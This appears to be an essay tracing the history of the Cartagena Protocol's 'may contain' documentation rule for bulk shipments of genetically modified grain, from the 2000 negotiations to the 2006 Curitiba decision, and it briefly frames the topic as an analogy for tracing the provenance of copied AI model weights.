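# "May contain" rules for shipments of modified organisms, and what they suggest for tracking copied AI model weights

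## Modified crops in bulk trade and the papers that travel with them

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety is an international treaty on the safe handling, transport and use of living genetically modified organisms, especially when they cross borders. Governments adopted it in Montreal on 29 January 2000 as a supplement to the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, and it entered into force on 11 September 2003. It was the first binding international agreement on biosafety, according to the foreword of Mackenzie, Burhenne-Guilmin and colleagues' *An Explanatory Guide to the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* (2003). Member states must require papers with international shipments. Papers for seed and laboratory material must identify the organisms as modified, but for bulk grain bound for mills and feedlots, the 2000 text requires only a statement that the cargo "may contain" modified organisms.

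The "may contain" wording suits the grain trade because bulk grain mixes with other grain at nearly every stop and reaches the port with no record of the field it came from. AI model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, raise a related problem. Anyone with the file can copy it, alter it or merge it with another model, and pass on the result with no record of its origin.

### The treaty and its members

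The *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, 2000) defines a "living modified organism", or LMO, as a living organism with a novel combination of genetic material that comes from modern biotechnology. "Living" covers anything able to transfer or replicate genetic material, even viruses and sterile organisms, so a whole maize kernel counts but maize oil does not. "Modern biotechnology" means laboratory work on nucleic acids, such as recombinant DNA, or the fusion of cells from different taxonomic families. Either technique must overcome natural barriers to reproduction and fall outside traditional breeding.

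Shipping papers and approvals often refer to a narrower unit, the event. An event is one particular insertion of genetic material, from which a line of modified plants descends. If two companies each make maize resistant to the same insect, they have produced two events, and a country may approve one and not the other. *Documentation Requirements Under the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* (Garton, Falkner and Tarasofsky, 2006) explains that every modified line has its own event code. A short standard code, the unique identifier, identifies the event in databases and shipping papers.

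The Protocol binds its Parties, of which there were 173 in July 2026, including the European Union, according to the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety Ratification List* (2026). The newest is Sierra Leone, which ratified in June 2020. Most countries are Parties, but several of the largest grain exporters are not: the United States, Canada, Argentina, Australia and Russia. The exporters Brazil, Ukraine, Paraguay, Uruguay and South Africa are Parties, as are the importers China, Japan and Mexico.

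These absences limit what the Protocol requires. In most of the Protocol, a "transboundary movement" means a movement from one Party to another. For trade between a Party and a non-Party, Article 24 requires only that the movement be consistent with the Protocol's objective. The Protocol therefore does not oblige the United States government to make a maize exporter in Louisiana state anything about a cargo. An importing Party can still require papers under its own law.

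The Meeting of the Parties, called COP-MOP in official documents, makes decisions about the treaty. Members of the parent Convention that have not joined the Protocol may attend as observers but cannot take part in decisions. The latest meeting took place in Yerevan in October 2026, as part of a larger conference. *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), by the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, describes that conference.

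The Protocol also created the Biosafety Clearing-House, a public online database. Parties must post their biosafety laws there, along with summaries of their risk assessments and their final decisions on imports and releases. A Party that approves a modified crop for domestic use has fifteen days to post the decision if exporters might ship it abroad as food, feed or raw material. Non-Parties have no duty to post, but the treaty requires Parties to encourage them to contribute.

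### From the farm to the ship's hold

A commodity shipment, called LMO-FFP in official documents, is a cargo of modified organisms meant for direct use as food or feed, or for processing, rather than for planting. Such cargoes made up the vast majority of the modified organisms in trade when Garton and colleagues wrote in 2006, and the main crops were soya, maize, rapeseed and cotton. The route of a load of American maize shows how one of these cargoes is assembled.

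Suppose a farmer in Iowa plants a single modified variety of maize and knows which one it is. At harvest the kernels hold 18 to 30 percent moisture, and they need drying to about 13 or 14 percent before they will keep. A truck takes them to a local elevator, a plant that buys, dries, cleans, stores and sells grain. Local elevators get most of their grain directly from farmers, according to the *2024/2025 Corn Export Cargo Quality Report* (2025) from the U.S. Grains Council, the exporters' own promotional body. The truck empties into a receiving pit, and a conveyor lifts the maize into a bin, where it mixes with maize from neighbouring farms. After that, nobody can tell which kernel came from which farm.

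The elevator has little reason to prevent this. Buyers of bulk maize pay for a standard grade, such as "number 2 yellow corn", which depends on things like damage and cleanliness. Most modified crops carry traits that help the farmer, such as tolerance of a weedkiller, and make no difference to a feed mill. In the American system these crops need no separation and earn no premium, according to *The Changing Face of the U.S. Grain System* (2007), by the government economist Aziz Elbehri. An old survey by the American Corn Growers Foundation fits these incentives. In April 2007, only 26 percent of the 1,057 elevators it surveyed in 18 states required farmers to keep modified and unmodified varieties apart (ISAAA, *ACGF Survey*, 2007).

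The maize goes from the local elevator to a river elevator, which gathers enough grain to fill barges. A river elevator may get more than half of its maize from other elevators, so it mixes grain that was already mixed. One barge carries about as much as 70 trucks. Towboats push the barges downriver in groups called tows. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) estimates that a tow of fifteen barges holds about 875,000 bushels, or 1,000 truckloads. In 2024, workers in the New Orleans port region unloaded 33,715 grain barges.

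At the port the maize enters an export elevator, where operators sort grain into storage bins by type and grade, then deliberately mix it. USDA's *Export Elevator Overview* describes how an operator opens the gates under several bins at once, each by a precise amount, so that the blend on the conveyor belt meets the grade in the contract. A mechanical sampler sweeps through the stream every 12 to 25 seconds, and inspectors weigh the grain, grade the samples and may test for protein or mould toxins. If a portion fails, it goes back into the elevator, where staff usually clean it and mix it with better grain until it passes. The routine USDA describes includes no test for genetic modification events.

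A ship can load 60,000 tons of maize, roughly 2,400 truckloads, in less than two days. Several customers often divide the cargo on arrival.

A load's identity is lost at the first receiving pit, and each later stop adds to the farms a given kernel might have come from. Record-keeping rules recover a little of this information. Elbehri described new laws of the early 2000s that would require each firm to record its immediate supplier and its next customer. At best, these records can trace a cargo back to a group of elevators or farmers. An exporter who knows what farmers in the region plant can be almost sure that a cargo contains modified maize but still be unable to list the events in it or their proportions.

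### Keeping grain apart

A seller who wants to know what is in a cargo has to keep the crop separate from farm to buyer. The trade calls this identity preservation, and Elbehri describes several grades of it. In the loosest, which tolerates 1 to 5 percent of other material, ordinary elevators receive the special crop on separate days or at separate sites, or run their equipment empty before changing varieties. A "closed loop" uses contracts, inspections during the season and direct delivery to the end-user to hold impurities to about 1 percent. For small quantities, workers load and seal 20-foot shipping containers on or near the farm, which keeps impurities below 0.5 percent.

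Only a small part of the harvest travelled in any of these ways. Identity-preserved maize rose from less than 3 percent of the American crop in 1995 to 7.2 percent in 2003, and much of that was specialty maize, such as white or waxy types, which growers kept separate for reasons unrelated to genetic modification. Identity preservation also does not provide full traceability. The buyer knows the type of grain, which is confirmed by testing at each transfer, but the individual farmer's name is usually lost before the grain reaches the buyer.

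Even careful handlers end up with some stray material, because maize pollen drifts between fields and kernels left in pits and conveyors come out with the next load. Official texts call this unintended presence "adventitious or technically unavoidable". Regulators deal with it by setting a threshold, the share of modified material above which a duty to document or label applies. The Protocol sets no threshold, but Garton and colleagues reported national ones ranging from 0.9 percent in the European Union to 5 percent in Mexico, Canada and the United States. On a ship carrying 60,000 tons, the lower figure allows 540 tons of modified grain by weight and the higher one 3,000.

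### Three classes of papers

Article 18.2 of the Protocol sorts shipments by the buyer's intended use. Class (a) covers commodity shipments. Class (b) covers organisms for contained use, which means work inside a laboratory, greenhouse or other structure under measures that effectively limit contact with the outside environment. Class (c) covers organisms for deliberate release into the environment, chiefly seed for planting, and any other modified organisms within the Protocol's scope.

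| What the papers must state | (a) Food, feed or processing | (b) Contained use | (c) Release into the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence of modified organisms | The cargo "may contain" them | Clear identification as modified organisms | Clear identification as modified organisms |
| Which organisms | Nothing in the text of 2000 | Nothing | Identity and relevant traits or characteristics |
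| Intended use | Not for intentional introduction into the environment | Nothing | Nothing |
| Safe handling, storage, transport and use | Nothing | Any requirements | Any requirements |
| Contacts | A contact point | A contact point, with name and address of the receiving person and institution | A contact point and, as appropriate, names and addresses of importer and exporter |
| Declaration that the shipment conforms to the Protocol | No | No | Yes |

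The entry "nothing in the text of 2000" was provisional. A second sentence in class (a) required the Meeting of the Parties to decide on the detailed requirements, including the identity of the organisms and any unique identifier, within two years of the treaty's entry into force, which meant by 11 September 2005.

The classes differ more than the table shows, because the papers are only part of the system. Before the first shipment of a modified seed for planting, the exporting country must notify the importing country in writing or make the exporter do so. The importing country then has 90 days to acknowledge the notice and 270 days from receipt to communicate a decision, and its silence does not count as consent. Commodity shipments are exempt. Article 11 instead relies on the notice in the Clearing-House and leaves import decisions to each country's domestic law. A developing country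 without such a law may announce through the Clearing-House that it will decide on the first import of a given organism after a risk assessment, within 270 days. An importer of grain may therefore get no direct notice before the ship arrives, which makes the accompanying papers more important.

### Why an importer wants to know

Maize kernels shipped for feed can still grow if planted. Garton and colleagues point out that in hard times, people in many developing countries plant grain that arrived as food, and a modified variety can then become established in local farming without anyone having assessed it as a crop. The statement in the shipping papers about introduction into the environment records the purpose of the shipment, but it doesn't prevent a villager from planting the grain.

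The other reason is legal. Each country approves events on its own timetable, so an importing country may prohibit grain that is legal where it was grown. Around 2000, American farmers were planting some maize varieties that the European Union had not approved. These varieties covered a small fraction of the maize area, according to a text from the US State Department's International Information Programs, but exporters feared that mixing would delay or halt whole shipments. The fear was reasonable, because a few truckloads at a local elevator can put an unapproved event into a cargo worth millions of dollars.

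In the 2010s, Viptera, a modified maize, turned up in American shipments to China before the Chinese authorities had approved it. The National Grain and Feed Association estimated the loss to American maize farmers at $2.9 billion, as the website Genetic Literacy Project reported. The association represents the grain trade and had an interest in the estimate, so the figure is best read as a rough guide to the size of the loss.

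Importers with few laboratories gain the most from detailed papers. With a list of events, a customs laboratory knows what to test for, and officials can find the matching risk assessments in the Clearing-House. From a bare "may contain", an official in Mombasa learns only that the shipment might include modified grain and whom to ask about it. The official can search the Clearing-House for a list of events that farmers in the exporting country may lawfully grow, but cannot tell which of them are in the hold. If the ship sailed from a non-Party, that list may also have gaps, because the treaty does not oblige that country to keep it complete.

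## How "may contain" entered the treaty in January 2000

In February 1999, negotiators met in Cartagena, Colombia, to finish the treaty. Their earlier drafts had treated the documents for seed, laboratory material and bulk grain alike, according to *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, a 2003 history of the talks by the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity. The chair's text in Cartagena replaced the word "labelling" with "identification", but governments still could not agree on it. That month, the European Union proposed a clause that would have given an importing country's officials a list of organisms to check.

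The EU's "package proposal" divided the shipping documents by the buyer's intended use. Documents for a commodity shipment would clearly indicate that the cargo was modified organisms. They would also list the relevant organisms "from among those approved in the party of export", with the identity of each, a contact point and a reference to further information in the clearing-house. The full text is in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Decisions Adopted by the Conference of the Parties* (1999).

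The list may have been easier to compile than it looks. On one reading, an exporter of maize could have copied the approved maize events from the national register without testing the grain. The shipment might then not have contained every event on the list, but a customs laboratory could still have used the list to choose its tests.

CORDIS (1999), the EU's research news service, reported that the main producer countries rejected the EU's compromise because they feared for their commodity exports. The meeting ended without a treaty. "All agreed, all compromised, but for one small group of countries," the Ethiopian delegate Tewolde Egziabher said at the close, as quoted in GRAIN's *Sprouting up trade rush supersedes biosafety*.

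### The five negotiating groups

That small group was the Miami Group, made up of Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, the United States and Uruguay. The United States had not joined the parent Convention and attended as an observer, but it negotiated through the group, for which Canada usually spoke. In Cartagena the group asked to change a few words in the article on papers so that it would apply only to organisms subject to "advance informed agreement", the prior-consent procedure for seed, instead of everything within the scope of the Protocol. Because the group also wanted to keep bulk commodities out of that procedure, the change would have removed any treaty duty to put papers on a grain ship.

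The exporters' main reason was cost. Mackenzie and colleagues explain that some countries feared a clear identification rule would indirectly force them to separate modified from unmodified crops at every stage of production and shipping, and to keep out accidental traces. The fear was reasonable, because ordinary grain elevators mixed modified crops with the rest. Modified varieties made up about 25 percent of the maize and 40 percent of the soya planted in the United States in 1999, according to Multinational Monitor's *Biosafety Truce Reached* (2000).

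The Like-Minded Group contained most developing countries, including China, and Tewolde was its chief spokesperson. It wanted the importing country to give consent before the first shipment of any modified organism, including grain, though the importing country could waive the procedure for grain. Garton and colleagues report that importing countries also wanted the shipping papers to state that a shipment contained modified organisms and to specify the type. Many of these countries had few means of checking this themselves. Uganda's representative told the final session in Montreal that the country's human and institutional capacity in biotechnology and biosafety was still low. Imported grain also carried the risk that hungry farmers would plant it.

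The group cared enough about consent for commodities that in Cartagena it offered to give up several other demands in return for its wording on consent. These included an article on liability for damage and the treaty's extension to products made from modified organisms. The group could not get agreement to the trade.

The European Union's position was closer to that of the importers. It accepted less demanding documentation for grain than for seed but wanted the cargo marked and the organisms listed. It had domestic reasons for this. According to *Biosafety talks end on mixed note* (Lim, 2000), European law already required modified organisms to be separated and labelled, and under consumer pressure the EU had approved no new modified crop since April 1998. A European buyer needed to know about any unapproved genetic modification before the ship docked, and the exporter was best placed to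 supply that information.

Japan, Mexico, Norway, South Korea and Switzerland formed the Compromise Group, which Singapore and New Zealand later joined. Japan called itself the largest importer of modified organisms and wanted a treaty acceptable to all sides. At informal talks in Vienna in September 1999, the group's concept paper led to a framework for "adequate and differentiated" documentation, under which commodity shipments would need papers, but not the same ones as seed. The Swiss negotiator François Pythoud considers Vienna a significant success on commodities. He recalls in *Commodities* that the meeting also identified a belief that the importer should apply any measure on them. The environmental organisation Greenpeace was less impressed, and its *Glimmer of progress as Biosafety talks close* (1999) described the question of food and feed commodities as still open.

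The remaining group, the Central and Eastern European countries, wanted the consent procedure to cover all modified organisms, with a separate paragraph for commodities. They pressed for draft text when time ran short. In the published accounts, their statements on grain are about consent and include no separate demand about shipping documents.

### The week in Montreal

The formal session resumed in Montreal on 24 January 2000 under Juan Mayr, Colombia's environment minister. Mayr seated the delegates by group, let only the groups' spokespersons speak, and drew coloured stuffed animals from a bag to set the speaking order. A smaller contact group under Pythoud dealt with commodities. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on environmental talks, describes the contact group's debates in its *Summary report, 24–28 January 2000* (2000) but omits the speakers' names because the meetings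 were confidential.

Pythoud's group began on Monday with the EU proposal from Cartagena. Supporters of fuller documentation argued that it helps a country limit the damage after an accident, and that without it nobody can check whether a shipment complied with the treaty. One participant proposed strict documentation for organisms released into the environment, clear identification for those in contained use, and a simple indication for commodities. Others wanted every modified organism identified, on later shipments as well as the first.

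The objections were practical. One group insisted that commercial firms must be able to carry out the rules. Some delegates pointed out that a shipper cannot know a cargo's final destination or the exact quantity of modified organisms in it. There was also no agreed threshold for how much modified content would trigger the rules, which some delegates thought raised difficult legal questions. If one modified kernel were enough, almost any cargo from a country with modified crops would need papers. With any higher threshold, countries would need a way to measure the modified share and would have to agree on an acceptable error.

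On Wednesday Pythoud presented a chair's draft that kept the three classes. The groups now agreed that commodity papers should identify modified organisms in some way, but they disagreed about how specific the identification should be. One group wanted the papers to specify "any unique identification" as well as the "identity" of the organisms, which would have meant a code for each event. Another supported a statement that the organisms were not meant for release into the environment. A group that had difficulties with the requirements asked for square brackets, which negotiators use to mark text that has not been agreed. The delegates also bracketed a declaration that each shipment conformed to the Protocol, because they could not settle who should make it.

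By Thursday Pythoud could report near-agreement on the concepts, but the specific elements of identification were still unsettled. Ministers and group spokespersons spent most of Friday on two questions that looked harder: how far a country could restrict imports under scientific uncertainty, and how the Protocol related to World Trade Organization rules. Organisers moved the closing plenary from 6 pm to 9 pm, then to 11 pm. According to Lim, who followed the talks for the campaign group Third World Network, word had spread by 9 pm that negotiators had resolved both questions. Delegates in the hall later learned that the identification of commodities had become the obstacle.

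Mayr opened the plenary at 11:40 pm and suspended it just before midnight. Translators needed time to finish the draft, and the negotiating groups still had to agree on the paperwork for commodity shipments.

According to Lim's partisan but detailed account, Tewolde then gathered the Like-Minded Group at the front of the hall and explained that the Miami Group would accept only the words "may contain". Every other group, including the EU, had agreed, so whether there would be a Protocol depended on the Like-Minded Group. The delegate of Antigua and Barbuda called the clause unacceptable but would not block consensus, and nobody else objected.

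Mayr reconvened the plenary at 4:40 am on Saturday 29 January and recommended the draft treaty with one amendment, a new version of Article 18.2(a), which he read aloud. Delegates adopted the Protocol by acclamation at 4:50 am.

Some delegates were surprised that the talks had nearly stalled over paperwork. The Bulletin's analysis explains this convincingly. Governments could accept vague wording on precaution or trade law and interpret it differently at home, but handling and documenting grain had an immediate cost that wording could not hide. Documentation rules were also the most concrete first step in carrying out the treaty.

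### Article 18.2(a), phrase by phrase

The final clause kept the EU's idea of separate papers for commodities and lost most of the content the EU had proposed for them.

| Element of the commodity papers | EU proposal, February 1999 | Adopted text, January 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Clearly indicated as modified organisms | "May contain" modified organisms |
| Which organisms | List drawn from those approved in the exporting country | Left to a later decision |
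| Intended use | No statement | Not intended for intentional introduction into the environment |
| Further information | Contact point and pointer to the clearing-house | Contact point |
| Declaration of conformity with the Protocol | Yes | No |
| Next step | Review of effectiveness within three years of entry into force | Decision on details within two years of entry into force |

The words "Each Party shall take measures to require" place the duty on governments, which must turn it into domestic law before it binds a grain company. The duty applies to importing and exporting countries alike, and it gave importers a treaty basis for demanding papers. Governments kept control over the method, since the article does not specify which document should carry the information or in what language. A Miami Group country that stayed outside the Protocol would have no duty.

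The treaty requires shipping papers to carry wording that "clearly identifies that they 'may contain' living modified organisms." The rule covered bulk grain, as importers wanted and as the Miami Group had tried to prevent a year earlier. Garton and colleagues report that negotiators chose "may contain" over "contains" to calm exporters' fears that they would have to identify every modified organism in a shipment. The sentence is odd if read literally, because "they" refers to living modified organisms. The rule therefore applies to a cargo because it has modified organisms in it, but the shipper has to admit only that it might.

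**"Not intended for intentional introduction into the environment"** repeats the limit that Article 7 sets on the consent procedure for seed. The phrase confirmed to exporters that grain shipments came under the lighter rules. It also gave importers written notice that nobody had offered the grain as seed, which an official could cite against a dealer who sold it for planting. Beverley Thorpe, a Greenpeace campaigner, objected to the distinction because people can use the same grain as seed, food or feed.

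The treaty requires "a contact point for further information", which gives an importer with doubts about a cargo somebody to ask. It does not specify who that person must be, what they must know or how quickly they must answer. Even a helpful contact may have no list of the genetic modification events in the cargo. The phrase therefore required little of exporters, and its usefulness to importers depended on what records the contact could draw on.

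Importing countries got the second sentence, which required a decision "no later than two years after the date of entry into force", in return for accepting the first. Its mention of "any unique identification" kept the event code on the agenda. The sentence also moved the decision to a body in which only parties to the Protocol could take part in decisions, and most of the Miami Group turned out not to be parties.

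The sentence gave exporters time. It set a deadline for a decision without settling the result, and no stricter rule would take effect if governments missed it. Mackenzie and colleagues conclude that the clause avoids the question of costly separation, "temporarily at least". Governments soon disagreed about what the sentence promised, and later meetings had to settle the argument. A paper from the Convention on Biological Diversity for the first Meeting of the Parties records Australia's suggestion that governments gain experience with the basic statement before considering the details.

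### What a reader can learn from "may contain"

A customs official who saw "may contain" on the papers for a shipment of American maize around 2000 probably learned nothing new. For an ordinary mixed cargo, "contains" would almost always have been true as well. Suppose, for simplicity, that a quarter of farms grew modified maize and that a cargo combined the harvests of twenty farms picked at random. The chance that all twenty grew unmodified maize is 0.75 to the 20th power, or about 0.3 percent. A real ship carried maize from far more farms, which makes the chance even smaller.

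Exporters still had reasons to resist "contains." The word makes a claim about a particular hold, and someone has to be accountable for that claim. A shipper whose region grew little modified maize would have to test the grain or guess. The importers' version also required shippers to identify the organisms, which was much harder. "May contain" required no separation, as Lim and *Multinational Monitor* both observed, so elevators could keep mixing modified and unmodified grain.

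The phrase is also very hard to disprove, because "may contain" is consistent with a laboratory finding that none of the kernels in the hold are modified, that 5 percent are, or that all of them are. One good test could disprove a list of three events by finding a fourth. Garton and colleagues note that the weaker wording limits the chance of non-compliance proceedings. An exporter can still break the rule by leaving the statement off a cargo that contains modified organisms, but the importer would usually have to test the grain to find out.

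"May contain" can help officials if exporters write it only where there is a real chance of modified grain. A cargo without the phrase is then probably unmodified, and officials can concentrate on the rest. The phrase also alerts the buyer and can trigger checks under the importing country's own law. However, Article 18 attaches no penalty to overuse, so a cautious exporter has good reason to print it on every shipment. The more exporters do so, the less an official can conclude from it. Even when exporters use it sparingly, the phrase doesn't identify the specific genetic modification, or "event", that a cargo may contain.

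### How the parties described the result

Frank Loy, the head of the American delegation, called the agreement "not perfect" but was "particularly happy" that it avoided "costly and unworkable documentation requirements" (Loy 2000, *Press Statement Upon Adoption of the Biosafety Protocol*). Canada's representative praised its "workable requirements" for identification, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's record. The National Corn Growers Association, whose representatives had advised the American negotiators, also approved. "We can trade [GMO] corn under this protocol today," said Susan Keith, its senior director of public policy. But Richard Lugar, a US senator who supported biotechnology, attacked even this labelling rule.

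European officials presented the same clause as a gain. The environment commissioner, Margot Wallström, spoke of a "historic moment", though she had hoped for more progress in some fields. Her spokesperson listed documentation for bulk commodities among three achievements won from the Miami Group, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission very pleased about Montreal results* (2000). The news agency added that the EU had not obtained the labelling it wanted, but interpreted the two-year promise as a commitment to move towards it. Later that year, the European Commission claimed in its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2000) that the Community had reached "all its main objectives". That is hard to reconcile with the list of organisms the Community had asked for in Cartagena, unless the Commission counted the promise of a later decision as success.

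The American and European accounts of the clause are compatible, because Loy compared it with the detailed paperwork that exporters had feared, while Wallström's spokesperson compared it with a treaty that might have left grain out altogether.

Campaign groups welcomed the treaty but disliked the clause. Chee Yoke Ling of the Third World Network, speaking for civil society groups at the closing plenary, called the agreement historic but the Miami Group's last-hour change disappointing. "The demand for segregation and labelling will not stop," she said. Lim herself said the Miami Group had "held the world hostage". But many of the non-governmental observers Lim cites expected exporters to separate and label modified crops eventually, whatever the treaty required, because the public would insist on it. The Bulletin's analysts also thought market preferences were more likely to influence the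 rule than to be influenced by it.

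## From the interim rule of 2004 to the Curitiba decision of 2006

The first Meeting of the Parties opened in Kuala Lumpur in February 2004, nineteen months before the treaty's deadline for settling the detailed requirements for commodity shipping documents. Importing countries wanted the documents to list the name and unique identifier of every modified organism in a cargo, preferably separately from the invoice. Exporters replied that they could not identify every organism in mixed grain and that "may contain" was sufficient warning. Most of the large exporters were outside the Protocol and could only voice objections. Garton and colleagues credit Brazil and Mexico, two Parties with a developing interest in exporting modified crops, with keeping the words "may contain" in the outcome.

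### Requested, urged, encouraged

The Parties settled on an interim decision, BS-I/6, until they could agree on the details. Its text is in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Taking a decision on the detailed identification/documentation requirements of living modified organisms* (2005). The decision uses progressively weaker verbs for more useful information.

The Parties *requested* each other to ensure that the papers carried the "may contain" statement, the sentence about introduction into the environment and the details of a contact point. These could go on a commercial invoice or another document already in use. The Parties only *urged* each other to require the names of the organisms and the event code or unique identifier. If an exporter knew that a cargo intentionally contained modified organisms, the Parties *encouraged* each other to have the exporter declare that it "contains"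 them and identify them where possible. A country could do everything the Parties had requested and still let a ship leave with no event listed on its papers. The requested items were almost the same as those in Article 18, so the strongest part of the rule added little to what the article already required.

The meeting also created an expert group, open to all governments, to draft the final decision. Governments had until 30 June 2004 to send their views on the "may contain" wording, on thresholds for mixed cargoes and on what a statement of identity should include. The experts met in Montreal for three days in March 2005 but could not agree. Their chair was François Pythoud, the Swiss negotiator who had run the commodity talks in 2000. He forwarded his own text and warned that it did not represent consensus.

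Pythoud's text separated cargoes by what the exporter knew. If a cargo intentionally contained modified organisms, the exporter would write "contains" on the papers and give names and event codes. An exporter who did not know whether the cargo held modified organisms, or which ones, would write that it "may contain" organisms of that commodity approved in the country of origin, and would name the country. The exporter would also give the internet address of the Biosafety Clearing-House, where the importer could look for the events. Exporters of mixed grain would therefore not have had to write a list.

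### Why the Montreal meeting failed in 2005

The second Meeting of the Parties, held in Montreal from 30 May to 3 June 2005, was the last before the 11 September deadline. Kiribati, speaking for Asia and the Pacific, told the opening session that most Parties wanted to remove "may contain" and use a separate document, according to the official report of the Convention on Biological Diversity. The African Group wanted exporters to identify all approved organisms and keep every trace of unapproved ones out of commodity shipments. A contact group led by Pythoud and Nematollah Khansari of Iran worked from Tuesday until 3 a.m. on Friday.

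It spent most of its time on lists. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 25 May* (2005) describes competing proposals for what an exporter should list when it doesn't know exactly what is in a shipment. Some would have covered the organisms approved or grown in the exporting country, others only those approved in the importing country. Suppose an exporting country has approved ten maize events, its farmers grow six of them, and the importing country has approved four of those six. An exporter can copy the list of ten from a register, but it includes four events that nobody grows. Listing the six requires some knowledge of what farmers plant. Listing only the four implies that the other two are absent, which an exporter of mixed grain cannot promise without separating or testing the crop.

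Importers distrusted any rule that would let exporters claim not to know what a shipment contained. They also feared that exporters would list every approved event to avoid being more precise. One proposal would have let each importing country decide whether it wanted a full list. Other Parties replied that full specification went beyond what Article 18 and the interim decision called for.

The dispute over thresholds was narrower but just as hard to resolve. Most Parties accepted a sentence noting that countries may set their own thresholds for unintended presence. New Zealand wanted to replace it with a statement that such traces do not trigger the documentation rules. Lim (2005), in *Questions asked in New Zealand Parliament on government's stance at MOP 2*, reports that the New Zealand delegates gave no substantive reason, and that a co-chair told them, "I will continue to push you until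 I get a good explanation."

New Zealand had a reasonable concern. It exported conventional crops, not modified ones, but a few stray modified seeds could have brought an ordinary cargo under the rules for modified organisms. Its environment minister, Marian Hobbs, told Parliament on 9 June that the proposed text contained measures that could have "impacted seriously on our exports". She had already said frankly that the country ratified the Protocol to be "inside the tent", where it could influence the rules and keep them from becoming a barrier to trade.

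Importers also wanted a separate document, because the authority responsible for biosafety may never see a commercial invoice. The contact group had agreed to list a stand-alone document among several options, but on Friday Brazil asked to put that text back into square brackets. Brazil also proposed that a cargo known to contain modified organisms should carry the word "contains" only if "it is not a commodity", according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Second Meeting of the Conference of the Parties serving as the Meeting* (2005). Taken literally, this would have meant that bulk grain shipments never had to carry the word.

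Switzerland then offered a compromise and asked the Parties to adopt it without amendment. Every cargo's papers would list names and event codes under either "may contain" or "contains", and countries could set their own thresholds. The "may contain" statement would refer to organisms approved in the importing country, whereas Brazil's wording had referred to approval in the country of origin. In the example above, the Swiss wording would mean using the list of four, which is the hardest one for a mixed cargo.

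The European Union, the African Group, Japan and several others were ready to accept the Swiss text as a package. Panama objected because it kept "may contain", while Iran and the Asia and Pacific Group preferred an earlier draft. In the closing session Brazil and New Zealand formally objected, which was enough to defeat the text because the meeting worked by consensus. Brazil also expressed "strong reservations" about how the process had been run. Australia, attending as a non-Party, was content with the result and told the meeting that "no decision is better than a bad decision".

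Brazil had belonged to the Like-Minded Group of developing countries during the treaty negotiations, and its former allies took the objection badly. But Brazil's interests had changed. Garton and colleagues cite industry figures showing that Brazilian farmers planted 5 million hectares of modified crops in 2004 and 9.4 million in 2005, the largest increase in any exporting country.

The deadline passed in September without a decision, and the interim rule remained in force. The European Union insisted that the duty to decide still applied, so the next meeting, which Brazil was due to host, would have to take up the question.

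### The week in Curitiba

About 1,000 participants attended the third Meeting of the Parties in Curitiba from 13 to 17 March 2006. Ethiopia warned on behalf of the African countries that another failure would condemn the Protocol to death. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 March 2006* (2006) covers the meeting day by day.

On Tuesday, Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, announced a proposal that became the basis of the talks. If a production system preserved the identity of the modified organisms, the papers would state that the cargo "contains" them. Otherwise "may contain" would be enough at first, but by 2010 all commodity papers for modified organisms would have to use "contains".

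Observers attributed Brazil's change of position to its wish, as host, for a successful meeting, its environment ministry's increased influence, and its wide consultation at home. The International Centre for Trade and Sustainable Development (ICTSD), in *Constructive Ambiguity Saves LMO Labelling Discussions at MOP-3* (2006), also reports a more cynical theory, that Brazil expected to gain an advantage because it could separate its crops more easily than its Latin American competitors. According to Chetaille (2006), in *Un nouveau souffle pour le Protocole de Carthagène sur la biosécurité*, Brazil would accept the word "contains" only with a transition period. That condition fits both the generous and the cynical explanations, since it let Brazilian exporters keep shipping mixed grain for several years.

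New Zealand also softened its stance. Its representative suggested there "might have been some misunderstanding" about its position in Montreal. The country could accept both phrases, as long as the rules did not affect shipments of unmodified and especially organic goods. It still opposed any mention of thresholds, as did Brazil.

The resistance now came from Mexico, Paraguay and Peru. Paraguay had 1.8 million hectares of modified soya and feared losing business to Argentina and other exporters outside the Protocol. Peru grew no modified crops commercially but was drafting rules to promote biotechnology. Mexico grew few such crops, and its position is harder to explain by exports alone. Many observers attributed it to an arrangement on shipping papers that Mexico had made with the United States and Canada, neither of which was a Party.

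A small group negotiated through Thursday night and produced a draft by Friday noon. Birthe Ivars of Norway, who chaired the working group, presented a compromise on the understanding that one delegation would add an interpretative statement to the record. Mexico then learned that the statement would have no legal standing and withdrew its support. It wanted to put the names and event codes back into brackets and have governments send that information to the Clearing-House instead. The European Union replied that this contradicted the Protocol. It had a good case, because Article 18 expressly includes the organisms' identity among the details the Parties had to settle.

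In the closing session Mexico asked for more changes, including replacing "requests" with the weaker verb "urges". The EU objected that Mexico's changes would lower the standard set in Kuala Lumpur. The new verb would have weakened the rule for the basic "may contain" statement, which the Parties had already requested, but not for names and event codes, which the interim decision had only urged governments to require.

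The president suspended the session at 5:30 pm. When it resumed at 8:50, Ivars announced a package that kept the word "requests" and the names and codes on the papers. Mexico obtained a passage exempting trade with non-Parties and a paragraph inviting governments to send more information to the Clearing-House. Brazil called Mexico's amendments acceptable but unnecessary, and the Parties adopted the decision that evening.

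### Decision BS-III/10, step by step

The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Handling, transport, packaging and identification of living modified organisms* contains the full decision. Its central provision is paragraph 4, which covers organisms "in commercial production" and "authorized in accordance with domestic regulatory frameworks". The papers must comply with the importing country's requirements and carry a statement whose opening depends on what is known about the cargo:

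- If the identity of the modified organisms is known "through means such as identity preservation systems", the shipment **contains** them.
- If their identity is not known through such means, the shipment **may contain** one or more of them.

Whichever phrase applies, the rest of the statement must give the common and scientific names of the organisms, any commercial names, and the event code or, where one exists, the unique identifier. It must also give the internet address of the Clearing-House and repeat that the organisms are not intended for intentional introduction into the environment. Paragraph 3 adds a contact point, which may be the exporter, the importer or a public authority that a government designates.

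"Contains" and "may contain" differ less than the long dispute over them suggests, because even a "may contain" cargo needs a list of transformation events. In trade between Parties, importers thus ended up with a list of organisms, a contact point and a reference to the Clearing-House, which was much of what the European Union had proposed in 1999.

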